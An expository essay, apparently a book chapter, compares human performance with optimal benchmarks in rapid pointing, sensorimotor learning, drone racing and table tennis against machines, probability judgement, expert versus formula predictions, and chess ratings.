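When someone quickly touches the same dot on a screen a hundred times, the touches scatter around it. If touching some places near the dot loses points, the best place to aim depends on how far the finger is likely to stray. A low score can come from a poor choice of aim or from an unsteady hand, and researchers can measure the scatter to tell how much each contributes.

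### Touching a screen for points

Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy turned this problem into a game in *Statistical decision theory and the selection of rapid, goal-directed movements* (2003). A green circle and a red circle, each about 9 mm in radius, appeared close together on a touch screen, often overlapping. Participants had 0.7 seconds to touch the screen and received a large penalty if they were late. They earned 100 points for touching green and lost 0, 100 or 500 points for touching red, depending on the condition. A touch in the overlap counted as both, and the points were worth money. Participants first practised without penalties, which gave them a chance to learn how much their touches scattered and let the experimenters measure it.

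As at the bus stop, the best action is the one with the best average result, so participants should choose the aim point that maximises

average points = 100 × (chance of touching green) − penalty × (chance of touching red)

Both chances depend on the aim point and the person's scatter. For example, a hypothetical player's touches might have a standard deviation of 4.5 mm in each direction, which is realistic for this task. The red circle's centre is 9 mm to the left of the green circle's centre, so the red circle's edge runs through the middle of the green circle.

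| Aim point, to the right of green's centre | Chance of touching green | Chance of touching red | Average points if red costs 100 | Average points if red costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 86.5% | 39.7% | 47 | −112 |
| 2.25 mm | 83.1% | 23.2% | 60 | −33 |
| 4.5 mm | 73.1% | 11.3% | 62 | 16 |
| 6.75 mm | 57.6% | 4.5% | 53 | 35 |
| 9 mm | 39.7% | 1.5% | 38 | 32 |

Aiming at the middle of the green circle gives the best chance of hitting it but a poor score. If the penalty for hitting red is 100 points, the best aim point is 3.7 mm to the right of the middle, which earns about 62 points a touch. If the penalty is 500, the best aim point is 7.4 mm to the right, near the far edge of the green circle. Aiming there earns about 36 points a touch, and the player misses green almost half the time.

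The participants aimed further from the red circle when its penalty was larger or it overlapped more with the green one, in good agreement with the calculation. Most people's winnings were statistically indistinguishable from the maximum possible given the scatter in their pointing. They also shifted their aim as soon as the penalties changed, with no sign of gradual learning by trial and error.

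This is good planning, but when hitting red loses 100 points, the aim doesn't have to be precise. The invented player can aim anywhere from 2.3 to 5 mm to the right and still earn about 96% of the maximum. With a handful of participants in each experiment, a shortfall of 4% would be hard to detect. The 500-point penalty is a stricter test, since a player who aims at 4.5 mm instead of 7.4 mm earns less than half the maximum.

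People are also good at deciding how fast to move. *Trading off speed and accuracy in rapid, goal-directed movements* (Dean, Wu and Maloney, 2007) tested this with targets that steadily lost value until they were worth nothing. Moving more slowly made a hit more likely but worth less. The best speed differs between people because it depends on how much accuracy each person gains from extra time. The performance of 13 of the 16 participants was indistinguishable from optimal.

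### Learning a hidden shift

Participants in the pointing game could see both circles clearly. A tennis player, by contrast, is uncertain of the ball's speed, but can estimate it better by knowing which speeds are common. In *Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning* (2004), Körding and Wolpert tested whether people learn this kind of prior knowledge and give it the right weight.

Körding and Wolpert had ten participants reach 20 cm towards a target with a hand they could not see, while a cursor represented the fingertip. When the finger started moving, the cursor disappeared and the computer shifted it to the right, by 1 cm on average with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. To bring the hidden cursor to the target, participants had to move the finger to the left by the size of that trial's shift. Their only clue to that size was a tenth-of-a-second flash of the cursor at the halfway point.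 The cursor appeared as a sharp dot, a moderately blurred cloud or a very blurred cloud, and on some trials there was no flash. Each person made 2,000 reaches, and the researchers analysed the last 1,000. Afterwards, all ten said they had been unaware of the shift.

They had learned it all the same. When there was no flash, they pointed 0.97 cm to the left of the target on average, almost exactly the average shift. When there was a flash, the best estimate is a weighted average of the same kind as for sight and touch, with the prior in place of the second sense:

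estimated shift = *w* × 1 cm + (1 − *w*) × (shift seen in the flash)

*w* = σ<sub>seen</sub>² ÷ (σ<sub>seen</sub>² + 0.5²)

Here σ<sub>seen</sub> is the standard deviation, in centimetres, of people's errors in locating the flash by sight. Körding and Wolpert estimated it at 0.36 for the sharp dot, 0.67 for the moderate blur and 0.8 for the heavy blur. These values give the prior weights of 0.34, 0.64 and 0.72, respectively. If the shift looks like 2 cm, someone using these weights would correct for 1.66 cm when the flash is sharp and 1.28 cm when it is heavily blurred.

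The prior helps a lot when vision is poor. With the heaviest blur, a person who trusted only the flash would have a typical error of 0.8 cm. Ignoring the flash and always assuming a shift of 1 cm would reduce this to 0.5 cm, and optimally combining the two would reduce it to 0.42 cm.

Participants probably took their own uncertainty into account, rather than just learning which correction tends to work for each position of the flash. They saw where the cursor ended up only on trials with a sharp flash, so any such rule would have come from those trials and applied equally to the blurred ones. Instead, participants relied more on the average shift as the blur increased.

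The evidence for the exact weights is weaker. Unlike Ernst and Banks, Körding and Wolpert didn't measure visual uncertainty separately. They inferred it from the reaches by assuming that people followed the Bayesian rule, so the weights can't also confirm the rule. They say only that their results match it qualitatively. Hewitson, Sowman and Kaplan (2018) later replicated the main behavioural findings.

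People can also learn a more complicated prior, though it takes longer. Six new participants made 4,000 reaches over two days with shifts that clustered around two values 4 cm apart. Their corrections fitted a prior with two clusters, on average 4.8 cm apart.

### Where planning falls short

With one green and one red circle, the best aim point always lies on the line through their centres, so a player only has to decide how far along it to aim. Less regular layouts have no such line. Shih-Wei Wu and colleagues tested some in *Limits to human movement planning in tasks with asymmetric gain landscapes* (2006) and found that people no longer chose the aim point that would earn the most.

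People can also misjudge the scatter in their own movements. In *Testing whether humans have an accurate model of their own motor uncertainty in a speeded reaching task* (2013), Hang Zhang, Nathaniel Daw and Laurence Maloney trained people to hit targets quickly, then showed them pairs of targets of different shapes and sizes and asked which would be easier to hit. Everyone's touches scattered more up and down than from side to side, but almost everyone chose as if the scatter were equal in all directions. About half the participants also chose as if the variance of their touches were more than four times the true value.

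Even with an error that large, a player can win close to the maximum in the simple game. Suppose the invented player believes the standard deviation is 9 mm, twice the true figure, which makes the variance four times too large. With a 100-point penalty, the player would aim 6.1 mm to the right instead of 3.7 mm and earn 56.3 points a touch, 90% of the maximum of 62.4. A good score in the simple game is therefore weak evidence that people know their own scatter precisely. People may also use better knowledge of their scatter when they aim than when they compare targets without touching them.

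Planning two movements together seems to be harder than planning one. In *Sub-optimal allocation of time in sequential movements* (2009), Wu, Dal Martello and Maloney asked people to touch two targets in order within a single time limit. Participants could divide the time as they liked, and the best strategy was to leave more of it for the second target when it was worth more. All of them spent too long on the first movement, even when the second target was worth five times as much.

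Practice doesn't necessarily correct such errors. Keiji Ota and colleagues gave people a timing task in which the reward rose the later they responded, up to a deadline after which they got nothing. The best time to aim for is therefore before the deadline, and earlier still for people whose timing varies more. Over nine days and 2,250 trials, participants' timing became steadier and their scores rose, but those who had been aiming too close to the deadline, or too far ahead of it, kept doing so.

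Some shortfalls may reflect a lack of time to plan. *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory* found that people pointed less precisely when they had to start moving sooner. Their performance was generally close to the best possible for someone with a limited capacity to process information, a standard similar to the resource-rational one.

### Noise and delay in the body

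The maximum score in the pointing game depends on how steady the player's hand is. When touching red loses 100 points, the invented player, with a scatter of 4.5 mm, can score at most 62 points a touch, while someone with a scatter of 3 mm can score 85. Their best aim points are only 0.3 mm apart, so nearly all of the difference comes from steadiness. A robot finger with a scatter of 1 mm would score almost 100 by aiming at the invented player's best point, without choosing any better than that player.

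Human scatter comes partly from the muscles and the nerves that drive them. Christopher Harris and Daniel Wolpert proposed in *Signal-dependent noise determines motor planning* (1998) that the noise in a motor command grows with the strength of the command. Fast movements need strong commands, so they are less accurate. Harris and Wolpert showed that someone trying to land as precisely as possible despite this noise should move smoothly, speeding up and slowing down much as people do. On this account, people plan their movements well for the bodies they have. But Mark Churchland, Afsheen Afshar and Krishna Shenoy found in monkeys that brain activity before a reach began predicted some of the variation in its speed, so part of the noise enters before the muscles act.

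Delay is the other physical limit. People usually need about a fifth of a second to start responding to something they see, because signals take time to pass through the retina, several stages of processing in the brain and the nerves to the arm. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) reports a delay of roughly 230 milliseconds for elite table tennis players. In that time, a ball travelling at 20 metres per second covers 4.6 metres, which is more than the table's 2.74-metre length. Players therefore have to start responding based on a prediction of the shot, whereas a machine with a shorter delay can see more of the ball's flight first.

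### Drone races

Drone racing is a useful test because people and software can fly almost identical aircraft. Human pilots wear goggles that show video from the drone as they race it through a course of gates. In 2022 the autonomous drone Swift became the first to beat champion-level pilots in head-to-head races. Elia Kaufmann and colleagues, who built Swift, reported that it took about 40 milliseconds to turn what it sensed into a command, while expert pilots took an average of 220. Swift could also measure its own acceleration and rotation, which pilots on the ground cannot feel. The pilots had better video, at 120 images a second compared with Swift's 30.

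Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues (2025), in *On Your Own*, put lead-filled copies of the autonomous drone's computer and camera on the human pilots' drones so that the aircraft would match in weight and balance. The autonomous drone's software needed only 24 to 30 milliseconds to find the gates in an image, though computing and sending a command took additional time. The human champion was still faster, with a best lap of 5.04 seconds against the autonomous drone's 5.60.

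The robot's cautious flight plan probably accounts for much of this gap. With a full battery, its motors could produce thrust of about seven times its weight, but Bosello and colleagues planned its route as if the limit were 3.8 times, to allow for errors in their model of the drone. They also sent it through the centre of each gate for safety. The human pilot made better use of nearly the same drone, reaching a top speed of 25.6 metres per second compared with the robot's 21.2.

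A different team's drone won a knockout tournament against people in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the drone, which navigated with a single onboard camera and motion sensors and beat three human world champions in succession. A neural network with three layers of 64 artificial neurons flew it, sending commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. A person can't adjust four motors separately nearly that fast. A second, larger network found the gates in the camera's images, but the flying itself needed very little computation.

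The drone finished its first two heats against people in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, and no human in the tournament was faster than 19.14. But none of the three champions finished their heats against the drone, and the drone has no finishing time in the final. The human times come from heats against slower opponents, where pilots may have had little reason to take risks, so the difference of about two and a half seconds may overstate the drone's advantage in speed.

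But in the next season's final, in January 2026, the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat an autonomous drone from TII Racing by five heats to four. TII Racing had recorded the championship's fastest autonomous lap, at 12.03 seconds, according to Bernama's *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI*. Dajani's *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that Kim often let the drone take an early lead, flew cleanly and waited for it to crash. A researcher on the losing team said that Kim, unlike their drone, could recover from a mishap, and that unfamiliar lighting or turbulence from another drone could make the drone lose control.

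The machines very probably reacted faster than the pilots in all of these contests, but people still won two of the four. Fast reactions help most when a race unfolds in ways the software was trained for. Recovering from a bad bounce or a change in the light also requires having a good response ready.

### Table tennis

The difference in sensing is larger in table tennis. Sony AI's robot Ace takes 20.2 milliseconds from sensing to action, less than a tenth of the human figure, and its software can update its swing 1,000 times a second. *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players* lists 12 high-speed sensors. Nine are ordinary cameras that take 200 pictures a second, and the other three respond only to changes in brightness and are fast enough to measure the ball's spin. Ace's human opponent relies on two eyes and must infer much of the spin from the movement of the other player's racket, so the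 two sides have different information.

At first, these advantages weren't enough against professionals. In April 2025, Ace already had the 20-millisecond response but won only one game in seven against them. It won three of five matches against elite players, whom heise online's *Sony's table tennis robot beats top players* describes as having more than ten years of experience and training for about 20 hours a week.

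A year later, Ace was beating professionals regularly. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives results against eight of them between February and April 2026, and Ace won at least one match against seven. It won every match against Miyuu Kihara, then ranked 26th in the world among women, and Miu Hirano, then ranked 31st. It lost two-thirds of its matches against one of the men and every match against another. External umpires attended four of the nine sessions, including those with Kihara and Hirano.

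Faster sensing can explain only a little of this improvement, because the delay in detecting the ball fell only from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5. The engineers also gave Ace larger neural networks, trained it on shots from stronger opponents and rewarded it for moving early to where the ball would arrive. They fitted stronger motors and removed more than 4 kg from the robot's base. Since they made all these changes within a year, we can't tell from the results how much each one contributed.

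Ace hits the ball about as fast as the professionals do but cannot match their heaviest spin, so it does not have every physical advantage. Hirano thought it might rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men, because a man with a stronger serve or more power could break through its defence. Hirano also found it difficult to read because it showed no sign of discouragement or pressure. All eight professionals were playing Ace for the first time and might do better once they learned its habits. Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, said that the 2025 version had mostly learned how to strike the ball and could still improve its tactics and strategy.

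A humanoid robot may not see as a human does. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (August 2026) described a humanoid robot exchanging fast table tennis shots with the former champion at an opening ceremony. The humanoid players at that event had no onboard vision and relied on ten motion-capture cameras around the table, eight of them overhead.

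## Judging probability and risk

In the pointing game, people chose well without being told the probabilities, because practice had taught them roughly how much their touches scattered. People often do much worse when given probabilities in words or percentages. Kahneman and Tversky found many of the best-known errors, but their experiments usually show that an answer breaks a rule of probability and seldom show how much worse off the error leaves people.

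### The Linda problem

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave 142 students a short description of Linda, who was "31 years old, single, outspoken and very bright". As a philosophy student, she had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students had to choose whether it was more probable that Linda "is a bank teller" or that she "is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement".

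The longer statement was the choice of 85% of them. It can't be the more probable one, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. In general,

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Tversky and Kahneman call this error the conjunction fallacy. They attribute it to representativeness, the habit of judging how probable something is by how well it matches a stereotype. Linda sounds like a feminist and not much like a bank teller, so "feminist bank teller" seems to fit her better than "bank teller" does, even though it is less probable.

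When Tversky and Kahneman changed one statement to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement, 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. The new wording should have kept people from taking "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, a reading that would have made their answer reasonable. Tversky and Kahneman also asked doctors about patients, including one with a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. Across five such problems, an average of 91% of the doctors ranked a common symptom together with a rare one as more likely than the rare one alone. Of 62 doctors asked, 60 said they had not assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one.

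Training in statistics helped only when the two statements were easy to compare. In that case, 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error. When the two statements were part of a list of eight, 85% of a group of doctoral students in decision science made it.

A dice game in the same paper lets us measure the size of the error, which we can't do for Linda because nobody knows how likely she is to be a bank teller. The die had four green faces and two red ones, and students won $25 if the sequence they picked appeared somewhere in 20 rolls. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. The shorter one is more likely, since it appears whenever the longer one does, but the longer one looks more typical of a mostly green die. Of the students playing for real money, 65% picked the longer one. It has about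 an 8% chance of appearing, compared with 12% for the shorter one, so they gave up about a third of their expected winnings.

Tversky and Kahneman designed these problems to produce errors, and they point out that the results don't show how common such errors are in ordinary life.

### Base rates and anchors

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people read short personality sketches and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group learned that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other that the numbers were reversed. These proportions, called base rates, should serve as the prior. Suppose a sketch fits engineers four times as often as lawyers. The chance that it describes an engineer is then 90% if the pool has 70 engineers and 63% if it has 30. But the two groups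 gave essentially the same answers.

Participants understood the base rates, because they correctly answered 70% or 30% when they had no sketch. But one sketch described Dick, an able and well-liked married man of 30, without suggesting either job. Participants put his chance of being an engineer at 50% whether the base rate was 70% or 30%, so even an uninformative description made them abandon a correct prior.

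People also neglect sample size. In one study, 95 students judged whether a large hospital with about 45 births a day or a small one with about 15 would have more days in a year when over 60% of the babies were boys. Of these students, 53 thought the numbers would be about the same, and the rest split evenly between the two hospitals. The small hospital should have about 55 such days and the large one about 25, because percentages vary more in small samples.

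Anchoring is people's tendency to keep an estimate too close to its starting point. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, then asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

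The starting point can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. High-school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 for those who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × ... × 8 and 2,250 for those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × ... × 1. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman think anchoring also helps explain why people are too sure of their estimates. When people give a range that they are 98% sure contains some quantity, the true value falls outside it about 30% of the time. Perhaps they start from their best guess and don't move far enough in either direction.

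### The mammography problem

Neglecting base rates can have serious consequences when a doctor interprets a medical test. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) discusses a problem adapted from David Eddy's work. A 40-year-old woman who goes for routine screening has a 1% chance of having breast cancer. Her mammogram has an 80% chance of being positive if she has cancer and a 9.6% chance if she doesn't. If her mammogram is positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

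chance of cancer = (0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 7.8%

Eddy reported that 95 out of 100 physicians put the chance that a woman with a positive test has cancer between 70% and 80%, roughly ten times too high. Their answers are close to the test's detection rate, which is the chance that a woman with cancer tests positive.

The answer is easier to see with whole numbers of people. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 95 test positive too. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive, or 7.8%, have cancer.

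Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argue that people evolved to learn by counting the cases they met, and that percentages are too recent for the mind to have adapted to them. Counts also make the arithmetic shorter because the 8 and the 95 already include the base rate, so nobody has to multiply by it.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) gave 60 students in Salzburg 15 problems that called for Bayesian reasoning. They counted an answer as Bayesian only if the number was right and the student's written working showed the right method. 16% of answers met this standard when the problems used probabilities, compared with 46% when they used counts. A shorter version that needed less arithmetic raised these figures to 28% and 50%. In their later work (1999), 8% of physicians came close to the right answer to the mammography problem when it used probabilities, and 46% did when it used counts. Counts also reduce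 conjunction errors. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the larger figure for the second group. When the questions asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, 25% did.

In a second experiment, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage showed students frequencies as percentages of a group, such as the percentage of women with a disease, and the students gave no more Bayesian answers than with probabilities. An ideal observer would give the same answer in every format, so the extra errors with probabilities show how sensitive people are to how information is presented. Changing the format is an easy way to reduce errors, but even with counts, about half of the answers were wrong.

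### Everyday quantities

People may do better with quantities they know from ordinary life. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked 350 undergraduates to predict totals from a single number. For example, students predicted the final takings of a film that had made $10 million so far, or the length of a poem from which a friend had read out line 5.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum compared the predictions with a Bayesian calculation:

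P(total, given the amount so far) ∝ P(amount so far, given the total) × P(total)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is 1 ÷ total if the total is at least as large as the amount so far, and zero otherwise. This assumes that people are equally likely to come across a film or a life at any stage. The second factor is the prior, which Griffiths and Tenenbaum took from real records. The best guess is the median, the value that the true total is equally likely to fall above or below.

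The right way to extrapolate depends on the prior. Men's life spans roughly follow a bell curve around 75 years, so 75 is a sensible guess for a man of 18 or 39, while a man of 96 will probably not live much longer. Film takings are different, because most films earn little and a few earn enormous amounts. Their prior is roughly proportional to total<sup>−γ</sup>, where γ is a constant. The chance that a film's total exceeds some value *x* is then (amount so far ÷ *x*)<sup>γ</sup>. Setting this to one half gives

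best guess = 2<sup>1/γ</sup> × amount so far

A γ of about 1.7 fits real films, so the best guess for a film's total takings is 1.5 times what it has made so far. A film that has made $40 million should end up with about $60 million. The same rule would be absurd for human lifespans, since it would predict that a 10-year-old girl will die at 15.

The students' median predictions were indistinguishable from the best possible ones for life spans, film takings, film running times, the lengths of poems and the time US representatives spend in office. They were also close for cake baking times, which follow an irregular distribution. For the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs, the students extrapolated in the right way but overestimated how long a typical reign lasted. The best prediction adds a fixed number of years to the reign so far, about 6.5 according to the historical records. A separate group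 of students thought a typical reign lasted 30 years, which would mean adding about 12. Predictions calculated from this belief closely matched the ones the students made.

These results are good evidence that people's errors with Linda and the engineers don't extend to every judgement of uncertain quantities. But the close match was between the calculation and the students' median prediction, and each student made only one prediction of each kind. A reply by Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), with the same main title, *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, showed how little each person might need to know. They simulated people who remember only two examples, such as two poems. Each simulated person discards any example smaller than the number in the question and answers with the smallest one left. If none is left, the person adds 30% to the number in the question.

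The median of these crude answers fitted the students' predictions better than the Bayesian calculation in six of eight categories. The simulation's worst error was predicting that a man of 96 would live to about 125. The students' actual answers varied at least as much as the simulated ones, as they would if each student knew little. So the group's median prediction may have been close to the best possible even though most students' own predictions were not.

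### Deciding from a few mental samples

Each simulated student draws a small sample from memory and acts on it, without ever calculating a probability. In a resource-rational analysis published in 2014, Edward Vul and colleagues asked how many such samples a person should draw, given that each one takes time.

Suppose one of two options is right with probability 0.7. Full calculation always picks that option and is right 70% of the time. Someone who imagines a single outcome, drawn with the same odds, and goes with it will pick the likelier option 70% of the time and the other 30% of the time. This person is right in

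0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

of cases. Someone who imagines three outcomes and goes with the majority picks the likelier option 78.4% of the time and is right in

0.784 × 0.7 + 0.216 × 0.3 = 61%

of cases. The extra two samples add only about three percentage points. Whether they are worth drawing depends on how long it takes to act on each decision. The table assumes that each sample takes one second, that a person makes one decision after another, and that wrong answers cost nothing except time.

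| Samples | Chance of being right | Right answers an hour if acting takes 10 seconds | Right answers an hour if acting takes 50 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 50% | 180 | 36.0 |
| 1 | 58% | 190 | 40.9 |
| 3 | 61% | 170 | 41.7 |
| 5 | 63% | 152 | 41.5 |

Taking one sample is best when acting takes 10 seconds, and taking three is best when it takes 50. Lieder and Griffiths report that Vul and colleagues also found that very few samples are best for a wide range of everyday decisions.

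A person who decides from one sample will choose each option about as often as it is right. People and other animals often do this, which is called probability matching, although they would earn more by always choosing the likelier option. The theory also predicts that people will draw more samples when more is at stake. Lieder and Griffiths cite experiments in which people moved from matching towards always choosing the likelier option as the money at stake rose.

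Small samples give erratic estimates of probability. If someone remembers five rainy Mondays out of five, it would be rash to conclude that it always rains on Mondays. In 2020 Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater proposed that people correct for this by combining their samples with a prior. If *S* of a person's *N* samples contain the event, then

estimate = (*S* + β) ÷ (*N* + 2β)

where β sets how strongly the prior pulls estimates towards 50%. With β = 1, five rainy Mondays out of five give an estimate of 86%. If all true probabilities are equally common, this correction cuts the typical error with five samples from 18 percentage points to 15, so the pull towards the middle improves judgement on average.

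This correction could also explain some of the classic errors. It would make people's odds less extreme, and Tversky and Kahneman report that when people judge which of two urns a sample of coloured balls came from, their odds are far less extreme than the correct ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the conjunction fallacy arises because people draw fewer samples for a combination of events than for one event. Suppose a person thinks of five women like Linda when judging whether she is a bank teller, but only three when judging whether she is a feminist bank teller. If the true chances are 5% and 4%, the average estimates are 18% and 22%, which reverses their order. A person who drew fresh samples for each question would put the two in the wrong order about 80% of the time, close to the 85% in the experiment.

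The difference in sample size matters because, if people drew equally many samples for both questions, chance alone could produce the wrong order at most half the time. The explanation also seems incomplete, because the example works just as well if the added detail doesn't suit Linda at all. In the original experiments, Tversky and Kahneman found an almost perfect correlation between how probable people thought each statement about Linda was and how much they thought she resembled the people it described.

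### Adjusting from an anchor

The same reasoning applies to anchoring. Lieder's *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality* summarises a model published with three colleagues in 2018. In the model, a person starts from the anchor and makes small random adjustments, tending to keep those that lead to more plausible values. After a few hundred adjustments, the anchor no longer matters and the estimates match the Bayes-optimal ones. But each adjustment takes time, so it is usually best to stop long before then, while the estimate is still biased towards the anchor.

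A simplified example shows the trade-off. Suppose the anchor is 40 points from the best estimate, and each adjustment removes a tenth of the remaining distance. Each point of error costs one cent, and so does the time for each adjustment. Adjusting is worthwhile until the remaining distance falls below 10 points, because after that another adjustment saves less than a cent. The person should stop after 14 adjustments, about 9 points short of the best estimate. If errors cost twice as much, the best stopping point is about 5 points short, and if time costs twice as much instead, it is about 19 points short.

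Lieder and colleagues tested both predictions in two experiments. The bias grew when taking longer was penalized more heavily and shrank when errors were penalized more heavily, whether the researchers supplied the anchor or people came up with it themselves. This seems to conflict with Tversky and Kahneman's finding that paying people for accuracy made no difference. Lieder and colleagues report that their model can explain why incentives had mixed effects in earlier experiments, depending on other features of the task. But because the model can explain both why an effect appears and why it doesn't, it needs testing on new cases.

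Another of Lieder's models deals with people's tendency to overestimate the frequency of extreme events, such as terrorist attacks and lottery wins. When someone can imagine only a few outcomes before deciding, it is best to imagine each one in proportion to

probability × distance of its value from the average

Suppose an option has one chance in 1,000 of losing $1,000 and otherwise gains $1. The rare loss and the frequent gains nearly cancel in the average, so about half of the outcomes a person imagines should be the loss. Someone who imagined only a few outcomes, in proportion to their probability, would almost certainly overlook it. The decision should then correct for having imagined the loss far too often, but some bias remains when the person imagines few outcomes. In an experiment, people overestimated the frequency of events more when they judged them to be more extreme, as the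 model predicts.

These theories help explain the errors, but they don't show that people think as well as they could. Lieder and colleagues used a computer to search for the best decision strategies in a gambling task and found that people were at most 88% as resource-rational as they could be. In a planning task that Lieder and Griffiths review, people achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between decision quality and time spent, and their choices of what to think about matched the best strategy only about 55% of the time.

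### Can anyone check the cost of thinking?

All these results depend on how much time or effort researchers assume a sample or an adjustment takes. Commentators on Lieder and Griffiths's work objected, in several forms, that a convenient choice of this assumption can excuse almost any error. Ma and Woodford pointed out that there was no principled way to choose the assumptions and that published models differed widely in the limits they assumed. Bates, Sims and Jacobs proposed expressing every limit in a single measure, the amount of information that a channel can carry.

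Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Advancing rational analysis to the algorithmic level*, agree that identifying people's limits is a central difficulty, because a poor result could come from a bad strategy, a real limit on the mind, or both. But they deny that researchers may assume any limits they like, since their method requires evidence for each limit or a test of it. They also reject using a single measure for all limits, because some limits concern how much calculation people can do rather than how much information they can hold.

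In the anchoring experiments, researchers changed the penalties for taking time and for making errors, and the bias moved in the predicted directions. This is good evidence that people respond to the penalties, but weaker evidence that they stop adjusting at the best point, because someone who always made half as many adjustments as they should would respond in the same directions. To show that people stop at the best point, researchers would have to measure independently how much time and effort an adjustment takes, as Ernst and Banks measured the reliability of sight and touch before predicting how people would combine them.

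### Formulas against experts

People might do better in their own work than on laboratory puzzles, because they have experience and reasons to care. In many professions, researchers can compare experts' predictions with those of a simple statistical formula.

In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies from medicine, psychology and related fields that compared clinicians' predictions with those made by formulas. The predictions included diagnoses, responses to treatment and future criminal behaviour. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians were in 6% to 16%. In the rest, they were about equal. The clinicians' experience made little difference. Clinicians did worse relative to formulas when they had information from an interview, which suggests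 that they gave too much weight to their impressions.

A gap of 10% is modest, and many of these outcomes are hard for anyone to predict. But the best possible predictions from the same information must be at least as good as the simple formula's, so the gap between people and the ideal could be larger. The formula's main advantage is that it gives identical answers to identical cases, while people weigh evidence differently from one occasion to the next, as they did with the decks of striped cards.

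In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published a study of bail decisions in New York City. After an arrest, a judge decided whether the defendant would await trial at home or in jail, and state law directed the judge to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning program to predict that risk from the charge and the defendant's criminal record and age. They had records of more than 750,000 defendants from 2008 to 2013.

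The judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the program placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released then missed a court date. According to the study's simulations, following the program's ranking could have reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear.

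The problem with these estimates is that nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The program might rate two people as equally risky because their records match, while the judge jails one for a good reason the records don't show, such as threatening behaviour in court. Releasing that person could turn out worse than the program predicts.

Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using the fact that some judges are stricter than others and cases reach them more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers know what happened to all 90 people the lenient judge released. They can let the program choose 10 of them to jail, count how many of the other 80 missed court, and compare that with the number among the strict judge's 80. The program did better than the stricter judges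 in these comparisons too, and they use only observed outcomes, so its advantage doesn't depend entirely on guesses about what jailed people would have done if released. The headline figures do rely partly on such guesses, because reaching them would mean releasing some people the judges jailed.

Some of the apparent gap might also reflect aims that the program ignores, such as letting a parent keep a job. Kleinberg and colleagues checked several such aims and found that the program could reduce violent crime and racial disparities in jailing while also reducing failures to appear. They also trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions from the records. It outperformed the judges, which suggests that when judges departed from their usual practice, they were more often responding to irrelevant details than to useful information missing from the records.

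## Chess and Go, measured by handicap

Doctors and judges often predict wrongly because outcomes depend on things they cannot know. Chess and Go players don't face this problem, because nothing is hidden or left to luck. Every position therefore has a fixed result with perfect play, though no computer can work it out from the start of a full-size game. The computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Se-dol in 2016. Those matches showed that people fall short of perfect play, but they didn't measure the size of the gap.

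### What ratings leave out

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, then

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. A player with a lead of 100 points should score 64%, and one with a lead of 400 should score 91%. The formula uses only differences, and all ratings come from games between rated players. A perfect player has never played one, so nobody knows how high the scale goes.

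Results are also a poor measure of how good the winner is. Suppose a champion makes a losing mistake in 60% of games and a program makes one in 1%, and a game is a draw unless exactly one side makes such a mistake. The program would score 79.5% against the champion, and a perfect player would score 80%. They would be rated 235 and 241 points above the champion, a difference too small to detect without thousands of games. The blogger Scott Alexander makes a related point in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on Astral Codex Ten. If top players were 99% of the way to perfect chess and programs 99.9%, the programs could still win every time.

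Organisers can measure the gap between two players in units of the game itself by increasing the weaker player's head start until the two sides score about equally. The handicap also exposes the weaker player's mistakes. Someone with an extra rook almost certainly has a winning position before the first move, so whenever they fail to win, they have made a mistake, however well the opponent plays.

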